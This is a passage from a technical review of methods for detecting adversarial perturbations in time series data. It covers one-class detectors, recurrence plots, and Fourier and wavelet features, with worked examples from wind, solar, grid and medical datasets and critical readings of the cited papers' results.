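| 0.1 | about 10 a day | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | about 38 a day | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 48 a day | 0.80 |

### Early results on the UCR archive

Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues (2020) introduced this approach for adversarial time series in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data*. They gave sample entropy and DFA to a one-class SVM and tested it on FGSM and BIM attacks against series from the UCR archive. On the dataset where it performed best, the detector labelled 97% of all test samples correctly.

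Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar's *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* gives the test conditions for that figure and presents a successor that treats each series as an image. The attacks were those of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, with ε = 0.1, and the attacker did not know about the detector. The contamination level was 0.1. Some test sets held equal numbers of legitimate and perturbed samples, while others were one-third legitimate, one-third FGSM and one-third BIM. A detector that flags every perturbed sample and 10% of the legitimate ones scores 95% on the balanced sets and 97% on the mixed ones. A detector with 97% accuracy can therefore catch every attack and still raise about ten false alarms a day at the wind farm.

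The features were usable on only 72 of the 85 datasets and took degenerate values on the other 13. Short series could cause this, because sample entropy is infinite if no match continues (A is 0) and undefined if there are no matches at all. On some datasets the features can be computed but carry almost no information. Even a classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on the same two measures with labelled attacks scored only 51% to 53% on arterial pressure recordings from pigs, where guessing gives 50%.

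Kim and colleagues attribute the detectors' successes elsewhere to image-style attacks ignoring the local trend of the series. A ripple of ±0.1 is obvious even to the eye where the original series is nearly flat. An attack they designed to evade summary features was much harder to detect.

### A solar plant in Brazil

Santana, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Examples in Regression Tasks*, applied the approach to forecasting. They used the output of a 1,020-panel solar plant at the State University of Londrina, reported every fifteen minutes. They trained two forecasters on data from December 2019 to June 2020 and tested them on July and August. The forecasters were a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters at several time scales.

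The detector computes 11 features from each window: the minimum, mean, median, maximum, standard deviation, ratio of mean to maximum, ratio of minimum to maximum, entropy, a correlation measure, DFA and the Hurst exponent. It passes them to a one-class SVM or to LOF. If the detector flags a window, the forecaster receives the most recent accepted window instead.

Santana and colleagues tested an attacker who has much of the training data but doesn't know the forecaster. The attacker trains a logistic regression as a substitute on half of the stolen data, computes FGSM perturbations from the other half, and adds them to the plant's live data, so the perturbations aren't tailored to the windows they alter. They also repeat, because the gradient of a single-output logistic regression is always a multiple of the same weights, and FGSM therefore always produces one pattern of signs or its exact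 opposite. This repetition helps the defender, which makes the test weaker than one that computes a new perturbation for each window. The attack still increased the forecast error up to tenfold.

The attacks followed three patterns over time: randomly chosen inputs, every second input, and a sinusoidal pattern that alternates between about three attacked inputs and three untouched ones. In the last two patterns, about half of the inputs are perturbed, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 67%. Santana and colleagues report an average F1 close to 90%. The best results were 95.9% for LOF and 93.1% for the one-class SVM, both on the sinusoidal pattern. The detector settings behind these two scores were chosen using the test results, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. F1 fell as ν rose from 0.1 to 0.4, as expected from the cap in the table above.

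Perturbation size had the strongest correlation with detection performance, at 0.651, compared with 0.244 for the choice of detector and 0.016 for the attack pattern. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a linear fit, size accounts for 42% of the variation in performance, the detector for 6% and the pattern for almost none. The correlation for the pattern depends on how one numbers three unordered categories, but the plotted scores also show no clear difference between patterns.

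The size of the smallest attack is harder to establish because Santana and colleagues don't give the scaling behind ε. They state a range of 0.05 to 2, but the upper limit was probably 0.2, where their plots and error figures stop. Their significance test also uses a critical difference of 0.57, which fits 12 comparisons (three patterns at four sizes).

LOF had the higher F1 at small ε, and the one-class SVM had the higher F1 at large ε. LOF's advantage at small ε fits its sensitivity to small departures from tight groups, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's significance test. In that test, the one-class SVM ranks on average a full place above LOF on F1, which with only two detectors means it had the higher F1 in every comparison. The two analyses may have averaged over detector settings differently.

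In the same test, LOF had higher recall (detection rate) than the one-class SVM but lower precision. This is odd because LOF's contamination level was at most 0.0005, while the SVM's ν was at least 0.1. LOF could catch more attacks with lower precision only if its false alarm rate was also higher than the SVM's, which probably made that rate hundreds of times its contamination level. The change of season may explain this, since the training months run from the southern summer to the start of winter and the test months are in winter, when legitimate windows may well have differed from those in training.

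### Missed attacks and stale data

Santana and colleagues also measured how well the forecasters performed behind the detector. The table shows the increase in root mean squared error over the same forecaster's error without an attack, averaged over the three patterns:

| ε | LSTM, no detector | LSTM, one-class SVM | LSTM, LOF | TCN, no detector | TCN, one-class SVM | TCN, LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
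| 0.05 | 80% | 78% | 77% | 227% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 218% | 56% | 54% | 128% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.15 | 369% | 60% | 58% | 711% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 499% | 113% | 57% | 962% | 70% | 22% |

LOF reduced the TCN's added error from 711% to 20% at ε = 0.15, but reduced the LSTM's only from 80% to 77% at ε = 0.05. The TCN results make it unlikely that missed attacks explain the small reduction for the LSTM.

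Squared errors add up across windows, so they can be used to estimate how many perturbed windows LOF missed. At ε = 0.05, the undefended TCN's squared error is 3.27² = 10.7 times its normal value, an excess of 9.7. With LOF, the excess is 1.1. If a missed window adds as much squared error as the average perturbed window, LOF missed at most 1.1/9.7, or 11%, of the perturbed windows.

The detector examines only the input, so it should make the same decisions whichever forecaster it protects. The LSTM's excess squared error at ε = 0.05 is 2.24 without a detector and 2.14 with LOF. Missing 11% of the attacks would account for about 0.25 of that 2.14. The other 1.9 or so, nearly as much as the attack causes without a detector, comes from feeding the LSTM old data in place of perturbed windows and legitimate ones flagged by mistake.

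The results at larger ε support the same conclusion. With LOF, the LSTM's added error stays between 54% and 58% from ε = 0.10 to 0.20, while the damage from the attack without a defense more than doubles. Santana and colleagues suggest that the LSTM is affected more because it depends on an unbroken sequence. A missed attack can also do damage twice, because the detector stores the window as legitimate and may use it to replace the next flagged one.

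Santana and colleagues conclude that their approach "successfully detected low-magnitude attacks". The estimate above supports this at ε = 0.05, against an attacker who reuses a pattern and ignores the detector. But detecting attacks doesn't guarantee that the forecasts were safe. Santana and colleagues report that the error increase from low-magnitude attacks fell from above 200% to around 45% "in the worst case", but those figures are for the TCN, and the LSTM barely improved. Their conclusion also gives 77.6% as the largest remaining error increase, although the table contains one of 113%.

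The 113% figure is for the one-class SVM at ε = 0.20, where its F1 was higher than LOF's. F1 counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally, but at this perturbation size a missed attack harms the forecast far more. Forecast error is therefore a better guide than F1 for choosing a detector. The error table omits the important case where the detector runs with no attack. If attacks are rare, the detector would mostly be adding error through replacements made after false alarms.

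Repairing a flagged window may be better than replacing it. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits flagged electricity-demand data into coarse and fine components and shrinks the fine components that are small, using a similar clean window from the same customer to set the amount. This reduced the relative squared error between the perturbed and the clean input by up to 83%. Unlike the detector at the solar plant, this one was trained on labelled attacks.

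### Machines and patients with many normal states

Perturbations are harder to detect when legitimate data come from many operating states than when they come from one machine in one state, because the data are more spread out and a perturbed window is more likely to fall among them. In *DODEM*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) tested this kind of detector on simulated jet engine sensor readings used to predict an engine's remaining life. They computed 37 features per window, 25 of them learned by a neural network and the rest much like those used at the solar plant, and perturbed the readings with FGSM at ε = 0.1. LOF scored 100% on the simplest dataset, which had one operating condition and one type of fault, but only about 80% on the most complex, which had six conditions and two types of fault.

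These are F2 scores, which give more weight to the detection rate than F1 does. On average, LOF scored 89% and the one-class SVM 63%. At the solar plant, the one-class SVM had the higher F1 score, but LOF had the higher detection rate, which is consistent with its higher F2 score here. Gungor and colleagues report the best of six settings for each detector, again chosen using the test results.

On one dataset, LOF's F2 rose from 78% when 1% of the samples were perturbed to 98% when 20% were. The same detection rate (99%) and false alarm rate (1.4%) produce both scores, because F2, like F1, depends on the share of perturbed samples in the test. The rise therefore doesn't by itself support Gungor and colleagues' inference that scarce attacks are harder to recognise.

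Patients differ even more than engines. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) attacked models that predict blood glucose, sepsis and death from patients' records. A nearest-neighbour detector trained on all 12 diabetes patients missed many attacks on one patient whose glucose often exceeded 130 mg/dL without tampering, because the raised readings resembled that patient's normal ones. Training on the less vulnerable patients, with some perturbed examples added, increased the detection rate by an average of 16.2% against one attack and 3.93% against FGSM.

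The thresholds in these tests were far too loose for practical use. Elnawawy and colleagues set ν and contamination to 0.5 because some of their training sets were half perturbed, and they kept this value for detectors trained only on legitimate data, which therefore flag about half of all legitimate samples. Under FGSM, the one-class SVM's precision was only about 0.54 with either training method.

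Detectors can have a much lower false alarm rate when the attack is large. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on normal data from Purdue University's research reactor to predict its sensor signals, then flagged unusual residuals. They report over 93% accuracy with under 1% false alarms. The attacks replayed old recordings, which can differ greatly from the reactor's true state. Dahm and colleagues count stretches where the difference is small as undetectable, and argue that false data this close to the truth would do no harm. That may be reasonable when an operator is reading a gauge, but small changes can still mislead a model under adversarial attack.

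### Attacks that look too normal

One-class detectors usually flag samples that lie far from the legitimate data, so they can miss some false data that lie unusually close to the centre. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, studied attackers who replace a power grid's readings with a neural network's output. These attacks expose this weakness, although they don't add small perturbations to real readings. A network trained to reproduce past readings learns their predictable part and leaves out most of the random meter noise.

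Grid operators fit a physical model to each set of readings and add up the squared residuals, each divided by the variance of its meter's noise. In a simulated grid with 14 nodes, the median of this sum was 40 for legitimate readings and between 2 and 10 for the three attacks. The operator's standard test flags only sums above 57. Liu and colleagues also trained a one-class SVM and an autoencoder, a network that flags whatever it reconstructs badly, on the residuals from legitimate readings. Neither caught more than 6% of the attacks, and both flagged about 5% of legitimate readings.

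Liu and colleagues solved the problem by flagging sums below the 2.5th percentile of legitimate values as well as those above the 97.5th. This caught 89% to 99% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 4%. They did not test an attacker who adapts, for instance by adding artificial meter noise to the false readings. Similarly, a detector based on sample entropy that flags only extra irregularity will miss a window that an attacker has made too smooth.

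## Representations in which a small perturbation stands out

A perturbation that is small compared with a whole signal can be large compared with one component of it. A smooth series, for example, contains almost no rapid fluctuation, so a faint ripple can double the amount. A detector can therefore transform each window to separate the weak components from the strong ones, then examine the weak ones on their own.

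No transformation adds information, so none can raise the limit that the total variation distance sets on detection. But after a suitable transformation, a simple detector fitted only to legitimate data can come much closer to that limit.

### Recurrence plots

A recurrence plot is a square image that shows the distance between every pair of readings in a series. For a series of T readings, the entry in row t and column u is

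R(t, u) = |x(t) − x(u)|.

Many recurrence plots are black and white, with one colour for distances below a threshold and the other for the rest. *Resource-aware Time Series Imaging Classification for Wireless Link Layer Anomalies* (2021) describes this version and the plain matrix of distances. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar base their detector on the plain matrix, which preserves small changes that a threshold could hide.

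Suppose a wind farm reports 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10 MW. The standard deviation is 7.5 MW. An attacker adds +1, −1, +1, +1 and −1 MW, so the reports become 11, 19, 31, 21 and 9 MW. The table shows each distance before the attack and, where it changes, after it:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 → 8 | 20 | 10 | 0 → 2 |
| 2 | 10 → 8 | 0 | 10 → 12 | 0 → 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 → 12 | 0 | 10 | 20 → 22 |
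| 4 | 10 | 0 → 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 → 12 |
| 5 | 0 → 2 | 10 | 20 → 22 | 10 → 12 | 0 |

The distance between two readings changes only if the attacker moved them in opposite directions, and then it changes by 2 MW, twice the perturbation size. The change is clearest where the series had returned to an earlier value. For example, readings 1 and 5 were both 10 MW, so the distance between them was zero before the attack.

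In a longer, smooth series, neighbouring entries of the matrix are nearly equal, and the perturbation appears as small specks on an even background. Ordinary faults can look different. In the wireless study, for example, a sudden anomaly appears as a rectangle whose width matches the anomaly's length.

A change that leaves all distances the same does not show up in the plot. If the attacker adds 1 MW to every reading, the matrix does not change. A slow drift is almost as hard to see, because it changes neighbouring entries by nearly the same amount.

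### From the plot to a detector

Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar use two image-processing operations, opening and closing, to make the specks stand out. Opening replaces each pixel with the smallest value in its neighbourhood, then replaces each pixel of the result with the largest value in its neighbourhood. This removes bright specks narrower than the neighbourhood. Closing applies the two steps in reverse order and fills narrow dark gaps.

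With a neighbourhood of three pixels, the operations have the following effect on a row from a dark part of the plot:

| Version | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Perturbed row | 0 0 2 0 2 0 0 |
| After opening | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| After closing | 0 0 2 2 2 0 0 |

Opening erases the two specks, while closing merges them into one wider speck. Neither operation would change a legitimate row of zeros, and both would change a steady slope only at its ends. The three versions of the plot are therefore nearly the same for a smooth legitimate series but differ for a perturbed one.

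The detector computes features from each of the three versions of a series separately, and the one-class model learns which combinations of features are normal for that dataset. The detector does not rely on differences between the versions, because a noisy legitimate series also has specks that make its versions differ.

Before computing the features, the detector normalises the local contrast of each plot. It takes the weighted mean μ and weighted standard deviation s of the 7 × 7 pixels around each entry and calculates

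R′(t, u) = (R(t, u) − μ(t, u)) / (s(t, u) + 1).

A speck then counts for more in an even area than in a varied one. The 1 added to s prevents division by very small numbers. It is negligible in photographs with brightness values from 0 to 255, but it is large compared with the distances in a standardised series, so the effect there is modest. A speck that rises 0.1 above its surroundings keeps a value of about 0.1 if s is near 0 and drops to 0.05 if s is 1.

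Finally, the detector fits a generalised Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with adjustable tails, to the normalised values of each plot. The two fitted parameters from each of the three plots give six features per window. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar call these parameters the mean and variance, which is puzzling because a generalised Gaussian normally has a scale and a shape, and a mean and variance alone would describe an ordinary Gaussian. A one-class support vector machine fitted to legitimate windows then flags unusual combinations of the six features.

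### Results on the UCR archive

The test covered all 85 datasets of the archive. For FGSM and BIM, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar reused the perturbed series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had published, with ε = 0.1. At the same ε, they also ran PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM that carries part of each step over into the next. To make these two attacks subtler, they reduced the step size from 0.05 to 0.01.

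The new detector ranked above the earlier one, which is based on sample entropy and detrended fluctuation analysis, against all four attacks. The ranks show which detector was more accurate on more datasets, but the paper doesn't give detection rates or false alarm rates for this comparison.

Part of the advantage may be reliability, since the new features worked on every dataset, including the 13 where the earlier ones were unusable. The paper doesn't explain how those 13 count in the ranking. If they count as failures of the earlier detector, the new detector wins on them by default.

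Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar also described the plots using four standard measures of image texture, each with and without the opened and closed versions, and a set of 13 traditional recurrence statistics. Their six features ranked above all nine alternatives. Several texture measures did about as well as the earlier detector, and one did better, so the plot itself seems to account for much of the improvement. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar attribute this to the two-dimensional form being "more informative". The plot makes rough changes easier to measure, but it contains slightly less information than the series because it omits the average level.

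The new detector computed its features 3.65 times as fast as the earlier detector on average, and up to 7 times as fast. The advantage disappears for long series, because the plot of a series with T readings has T² entries. A window of 96 readings gives 9,216 entries, while the archive's longest series, with 2,709 readings, gives 7.3 million. On that series, the new detector ran at 0.62 times the speed of the earlier one.

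Random noise also makes a series rougher, so a useful detector needs to distinguish it from an attack. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar added Gaussian noise to legitimate samples from two datasets, 20 dB below the signal, the same strength as the perturbations. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the noisy samples were separate from both the legitimate and the perturbed ones, so the features reflect more than the amount of added power.

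The experiment does not show whether the detector would accept the noisy samples. A one-class model flags whatever lies outside the legitimate group, and the noisy samples lay outside it. Gaussian noise also changes readings by varying amounts, while FGSM changes every reading by exactly ±0.1. Adding +0.1 or −0.1 at random to each reading would have been a stricter control, because it would match the perturbation in the size of each change as well as in power.

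All these tests used ε = 0.1 and an attacker who did not know about the detector. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar leave two harder cases to future work: attackers who do know about it, and subtler methods such as the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the class. Smaller values of ε are also untested. A perturbation of ±0.01 changes each distance by at most 0.02, which ordinary roughness would probably hide in many series.

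### Why changes of sign spread across frequencies

The Fourier transform describes a window as a sum of waves. For frequency k, it computes

X(k) = (1/√T) · Σₜ x(t) · e^(−2πikt/T),

and |X(k)|² is the signal's power at that frequency. With this scaling, the powers add up to the sum of the squared readings, so the transform redistributes the signal's power without changing the total. A smooth series has nearly all its power at low frequencies.

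FGSM moves each reading by +ε or −ε. If H(k) is the Fourier transform of the perturbation, then

|H(k)|² = (1/T) · Σₜ Σₛ η(t)·η(s)·e^(−2πik(t−s)/T).

The T terms with t = s each equal ε². If the signs at different steps are unrelated, the other terms average to zero, so the expected power is ε² at every frequency.

Some of a perturbation's power can reach the high frequencies even when its signs are correlated from one step to the next. If each sign matches the previous one 90% of the time, runs of equal signs last ten steps on average. The lowest tenth of the frequencies then contains about 61% of the perturbation's power, and the remaining 39% lies above it.

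A smooth series, standardised to a power of 1 per reading, might have only 0.0001 of that power in the top 90% of its frequencies. An attacker then adds or subtracts 0.01 at each reading, choosing each sign independently at random. For a wind farm whose output has a standard deviation of 25 MW, that is a change of 0.25 MW. The perturbation has a power of 0.0001, spread roughly evenly across frequencies, so about 90% of it, or 0.00009, falls in the top band. Power in that band nearly doubles, from 0.0001 to about 0.00019, while total power rises by about 0.01%.

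For a window of 256 readings, the top band contains about 230 of the 256 Fourier coefficients. If the legitimate fluctuations there are Gaussian, chance alone varies the band's power by about 9% from window to window. A detector that flags windows with unusually high power in this band, with a false alarm rate of 5%, has these detection rates:

| ε | Increase in top-band power | Increase in standard deviations | Detection rate |
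|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 9.6 | over 99% |
| 0.005 | 23% | 2.4 | about 72% |
| 0.003 | 8% | 0.9 | about 22% |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | 0.1 | about 6% |

In independent noise with the same total power, the energy test did no better than guessing at ε = 0.01. Separating the frequencies makes much smaller perturbations detectable, but the detection rate still falls steeply once the perturbation's power drops below the normal power in the band.

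The formula for the best test with a known perturbation, d′² = ηᵀΣ⁻¹η, has a simple approximation here. If S(k) is the average power of the legitimate series at frequency k, and the statistics of the series don't change over time, then

d′² ≈ Σₖ |H(k)|² / S(k).

Each frequency contributes the ratio of the perturbation's power to the normal power there. In the example at ε = 0.01, the top band alone gives a separation of about 14 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in independent noise.

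### Measuring roughness directly

A detector can also measure high-frequency content without a Fourier transform, by comparing neighbouring readings. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, use the average squared second difference as a measure of roughness:

s(x) = (1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ (x(t−1) − 2x(t) + x(t+1))².

The second difference of a series, x(t−1) − 2x(t) + x(t+1), is zero for a straight line. Changes of ±ε with unrelated signs add 6ε² to its square on average, because the squares of the coefficients 1, −2 and 1 add up to 6.

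A pure daily cycle with 96 readings a day and a standard deviation of 1 has s = 0.000018. Randomly adding or subtracting 0.01 at each reading raises s to about 0.00062, a 34-fold increase. Real power data are less regular than a pure cycle, so s would rise by a smaller factor. Pialla and colleagues used s to compare attacks rather than to detect them. Of the attacks they ranked, BIM produced the roughest series, often with a visible sawtooth pattern.

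*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) uses a similar measure to detect perturbations in images. The detector divides the energy of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels by the image's total energy, and flags images with a high ratio. On a photograph of peppers, with changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, FGSM multiplied the ratio by 4.1 to 5.0 and PGD multiplied it by 1.9 to 2.2. Adding a smooth wave with the same maximum change altered the ratio by at most 1%.

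This illustrates the principle well but gives no detection rate, since it concerns a single image. PGD was the stronger attack but left less of a trace than FGSM. Corbino expects that an attacker who deliberately minimises the ratio will get it close to normal, but will succeed less often or need a larger perturbation.

### Where the high-frequency trace is missing

Frequency-based detection is useful in practice when attacks put power at frequencies where the series has little, as standard gradient attacks often do. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) measured the spectra of perturbations to radio signals and found that FGSM, PGD and two other attacks spread their power over the whole frequency range. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) reports that, in heart recordings, PGD leaves square-wave patterns that no real heart would produce. *Fre-CW* (2025),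 which presents an attack on forecasting models, also warns that high-frequency changes can expose an attack by disturbing the smoothness or periodicity of the series.

Image researchers have worked with this idea for longer. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) used a classifier trained on the Fourier magnitudes of images to detect three common attacks.

Perturbations may not always spread across frequencies, however. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) assumes that perturbations capped at each time step affect only the low frequencies of a radio signal. This assumption conflicts with the spectra that Wen and colleagues measured, but different models may well produce different perturbations.

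An attack can even reduce high-frequency power. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) compared the outputs of three networks that sharpen images. Attacks strongly increased power at the highest frequencies in the outputs of two networks, but reduced it at most of those frequencies in the third. The paper therefore recommends monitoring low, middle and high frequencies together. A detector that does so should also flag unusually low power.

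Noise in the legitimate series can hide a perturbation. If gusts and meter noise put 1% of the signal power in the wind farm series into the top band, equivalent to typical fluctuations of 2.5 MW, changes of ±0.01 raise the band's power by only 0.9%. The detection rate then falls from over 99% to about 6%. Variation between windows causes a similar problem. If the normal power in the band doubles between calm and gusty days, a doubling is not evidence of an attack.

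Smooth perturbations add no energy at the frequencies where the original series has little. Pialla and colleagues built an attack that penalises differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation. Across the UCR archive, it changed the classifier's prediction about as often as BIM did. A small neural network trained to tell perturbed series from legitimate ones was right 62% of the time for BIM and 54.5% for the smooth attack, where guessing gives 50%. The smooth attack had no fixed ε, so smoothness may not be the only reason for the difference.

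The smoothness penalty made the attack succeed less often on almost every dataset. Pialla and colleagues also report that smooth perturbations were particularly ineffective on some datasets, including those whose series are themselves smooth. This helps the defender, because frequency-based detectors also work best on smooth series.

### Wavelets and quiet stretches

The Fourier transform measures the power of each frequency over the whole window, so it mixes quiet stretches with busy ones. A wavelet transform keeps track of when a fluctuation happens as well as how fast it is. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, groups the readings into pairs and calculates a scaled sum and difference for each:

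a = (x(1) + x(2)) / √2 and d = (x(1) − x(2)) / √2.

The differences capture the fastest fluctuations at each point in the window. Repeating the calculation on the sums gives slower fluctuations over longer stretches.

Suppose the first half of a 256-reading window is calm and the second half gusty, with squared differences d² averaging 0.0001 in the calm half and 0.01 in the gusty half. Changes of ±0.01 with unrelated signs add 0.0001 to both averages. This raises the average over the whole window by 2% and doubles the average in the calm half. If the fluctuations are Gaussian, these increases are 0.11 and 5.7 standard deviations, respectively.

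Kim and colleagues measured how a BIM attack with ε = 0.1 changed the variance within groups of five consecutive readings. In a nearly flat stretch of the series, the attack multiplied this local variance by more than five at almost every point. The increase was smaller where the series itself varied widely.

### Combining Fourier and wavelet detectors

*ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) combined the two transforms and tested them at several perturbation sizes. It used six datasets, mostly recordings of human movement, with 3 to 24 sensor channels and 51 to 1,197 time steps per series, and attacked each with seven methods. Four of these, FGSM, BIM, MIM and AutoPGD (a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size), keep every change within a set limit, ε, which was 0.1 in the main test.

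The other three attacks have no such limit. DeepFool estimates where the boundary between two classes lies and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. ElasticNet favours changing only a few readings. Boundary Attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and gradually moves it closer to the original.

The detector learns how far the transformed legitimate series usually deviate from their average. It flags a new series whose deviation exceeds a high percentile of the deviations seen in training. Kocal and colleagues then calculate the share of series in a dataset that the detector flags with each of the two transforms, and take the higher share. They label the dataset clean if this share is below 13%, fully attacked if it is above 87%, and partially attacked if it is in between. They chose the 13% threshold by balancing false alarms against missed attacks on validation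 data.

The table shows the percentage of series flagged in each dataset, with the Fourier result first and the wavelet result second:

| Dataset | Legitimate | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 7.5 / 5.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 87.7 / 41.3 |
| ERing | 12.2 / 12.2 | 100 / 97.8 | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 57.0 |
| BasicMotions | 100 / 0 | 98.0 / 97.5 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
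| Cricket | 6.9 / 4.2 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 54.2 / 30.6 |
| NATOPS | 12.2 / 9.4 | 100 / 61.1 | 96.7 / 50.6 | 15.6 / 15.6 |
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 3.7 / 3.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98.7 / 100 |

The rule correctly labelled 40 of the 42 combinations of dataset and attack as fully attacked. The two errors were DeepFool on NATOPS and DeepFool on Cricket. Both detectors flagged nearly every series under ElasticNet and Boundary Attack, but the paper does not report how large those perturbations were.

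Without an attack, the rule gave the right answer for five of the six datasets. NATOPS passed narrowly. The Fourier detector flagged 22 of its 180 legitimate series, and two more would have exceeded the threshold. If an operator checked series individually and flagged any that either transform singled out, the false alarm rate would be higher than in either column. On ERing, it would be between 12% and 24%.

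On BasicMotions, the strangest case, the Fourier detector flagged all 40 legitimate series but none of the series perturbed by BIM, DeepFool, MIM, AutoPGD or ElasticNet. The rule therefore classified the clean dataset as fully attacked.

In a further test, Kocal and colleagues divided each dataset into five segments and attacked between one and four of them. On BasicMotions, the Fourier detector flagged no segments, attacked or legitimate, although it had previously flagged every legitimate series. Kocal and colleagues do not explain this reversal, so the Fourier results for this dataset are poor evidence about attacks.

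For DeepFool on NATOPS, the paper's text gives a detection rate of around 50%, but its table gives 15.6%. If the table is right, each detector flagged 28 of 180 perturbed series, and the Fourier detector also flagged 22 of 180 legitimate ones. That difference of six could easily be due to chance. Kocal and colleagues suggest that DeepFool's minimal changes leave little distortion in either time or frequency, although the same attack was easy to detect on three other datasets.

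### Detection at ε = 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01

Kocal and colleagues repeated the test at other sizes for the four attacks that have an adjustable ε. The next table averages their results over the four attacks and all six datasets. The last row gives the average false alarm rate:

| ε | Wavelet | Fourier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 83.3% |
| 0.1 | 91.4% | 83.0% |
| 0.01 | 44.1% | 56.6% |
| No attack | 5.8% | 23.8% |

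Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 made little difference to the wavelet detector's performance, but at 0.01 the detector missed more than half of the perturbed series. It still flagged them far more often than legitimate ones.

The BasicMotions dataset skews the averages in the Fourier column. Without it, the Fourier detector's average false alarm rate is 8.5%. Kocal and colleagues also attribute the lack of improvement between ε = 0.1 and 0.2 to this dataset, since a detector that works perfectly on five datasets and fails completely on the sixth averages 83.3%.

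The effect at ε = 0.01 is less clear. As a perturbation shrinks, any detector's detection rate must approach its false alarm rate, which was 100% for the Fourier detector on BasicMotions. The detector may therefore have flagged many of the BasicMotions series at ε = 0.01 only because it also flags legitimate ones. Its average detection rate on the other five datasets was between 48%, if it flagged all the BasicMotions series, and 68%, if it flagged none.

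The size of the smallest perturbation is uncertain, because ε is 0.01 in the tables and most of the discussion but 0.001 in the description of the experiment and a later passage on choosing models. The value in the tables is more likely to be correct. Kocal and colleagues don't state how they scaled the data, so ε = 0.01 may not mean a hundredth of a standard deviation, and the results aren't directly comparable with those from standardised series.

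When attacks are rare, most of the wavelet detector's alarms would be false. If an attacker perturbs 1 series in 1,000 at ε = 0.01, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

Judging a whole dataset at once tolerates more errors on individual series, but it can miss attacks on a small part of the data. On ArticularyWordRecognition, the Fourier detector flags 3.7% of legitimate series. Even if it also flagged every perturbed series, an attacker could alter about 9% of the series before the total share flagged reached 13%.

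The framework still uses data in which it has found an attack. A second classifier, trained on attacked data, assigns the attack to one of two broad groups, with an average accuracy of 89% on fully attacked datasets. The framework then finds the most similar known dataset, trains the three models that best resisted such attacks on that dataset, and keeps the best one. This lowered the attacks' success rate by 16.3% compared with choosing a model at random, but on fully attacked data, attacks still changed 23.6% of the chosen model's predictions for ArticularyWordRecognition and 42.9% for UWaveGestureLibrary.

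## Detectors trained on perturbed examples

A defender who owns the protected model can attack it and so produce as many perturbed samples as needed. The detector can then learn from labelled examples of both kinds. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, set out the usual procedure for images:

1. Train the classifier on legitimate data.
2. Attack it with one method at one ε, once for each training sample.
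3. Label the originals 0 and the perturbed copies 1.
4. Keep the classifier fixed and train a second, smaller network to predict the label.

Their detector takes its input from one of the classifier's internal layers, while the time series detectors in this section use the series itself or features computed from it.

### What the labels add

Let P(x) and Q(x) be the densities of legitimate and perturbed samples. With equal numbers of each and enough training data, the detector's output approaches

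p(x) = Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)).

Ranking samples by p(x) gives the same order as ranking them by Q(x)/P(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector with the same false alarm rate catches more of the attacks in Q than one that thresholds p(x). A one-class detector is trained only on samples from P, so it has to be sensitive to shifts in every direction in which an attack might move a sample.

Suppose a detector uses eight features that are independent and normally distributed in legitimate windows, each with a standard deviation of 1. The training attack moves the features by a total distance of 2 in one fixed direction. A one-class detector flags windows far from the centre in any direction. A detector trained on the attack flags only windows far along the attack's direction, which is the known-direction test again. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the detection rates are:

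| Direction of a new attack | Trained on the attack | One-class |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 64% | 24% |
| At right angles to it | 5% | 24% |
| Opposite | 0.01% | 24% |

Training a detector on labeled examples nearly triples its detection rate for the attack in the training data, but the detector almost never flags an attack that shifts the features in the opposite direction. For example, if the training attacks make series rougher, the detector may rate an unusually smooth series as especially unlikely to have been perturbed.

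Labelled examples help only if the attack is predictable. If an attacker chooses the signs of the changes at random for each window, labels can't raise the limits on detection in independent noise. Gradient attacks are more regular because they depend on the model. Against a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM uses one pattern of signs for one class and the reverse pattern for the other. In the earlier example with 256 readings and ε = 0.1σ, the energy test caught 6% of attacks. A detector that tests for both the learned pattern and its reverse catches 36%. If it is also given the true class, it can test for just one of them and catches 48%.

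### Separate labels for each class

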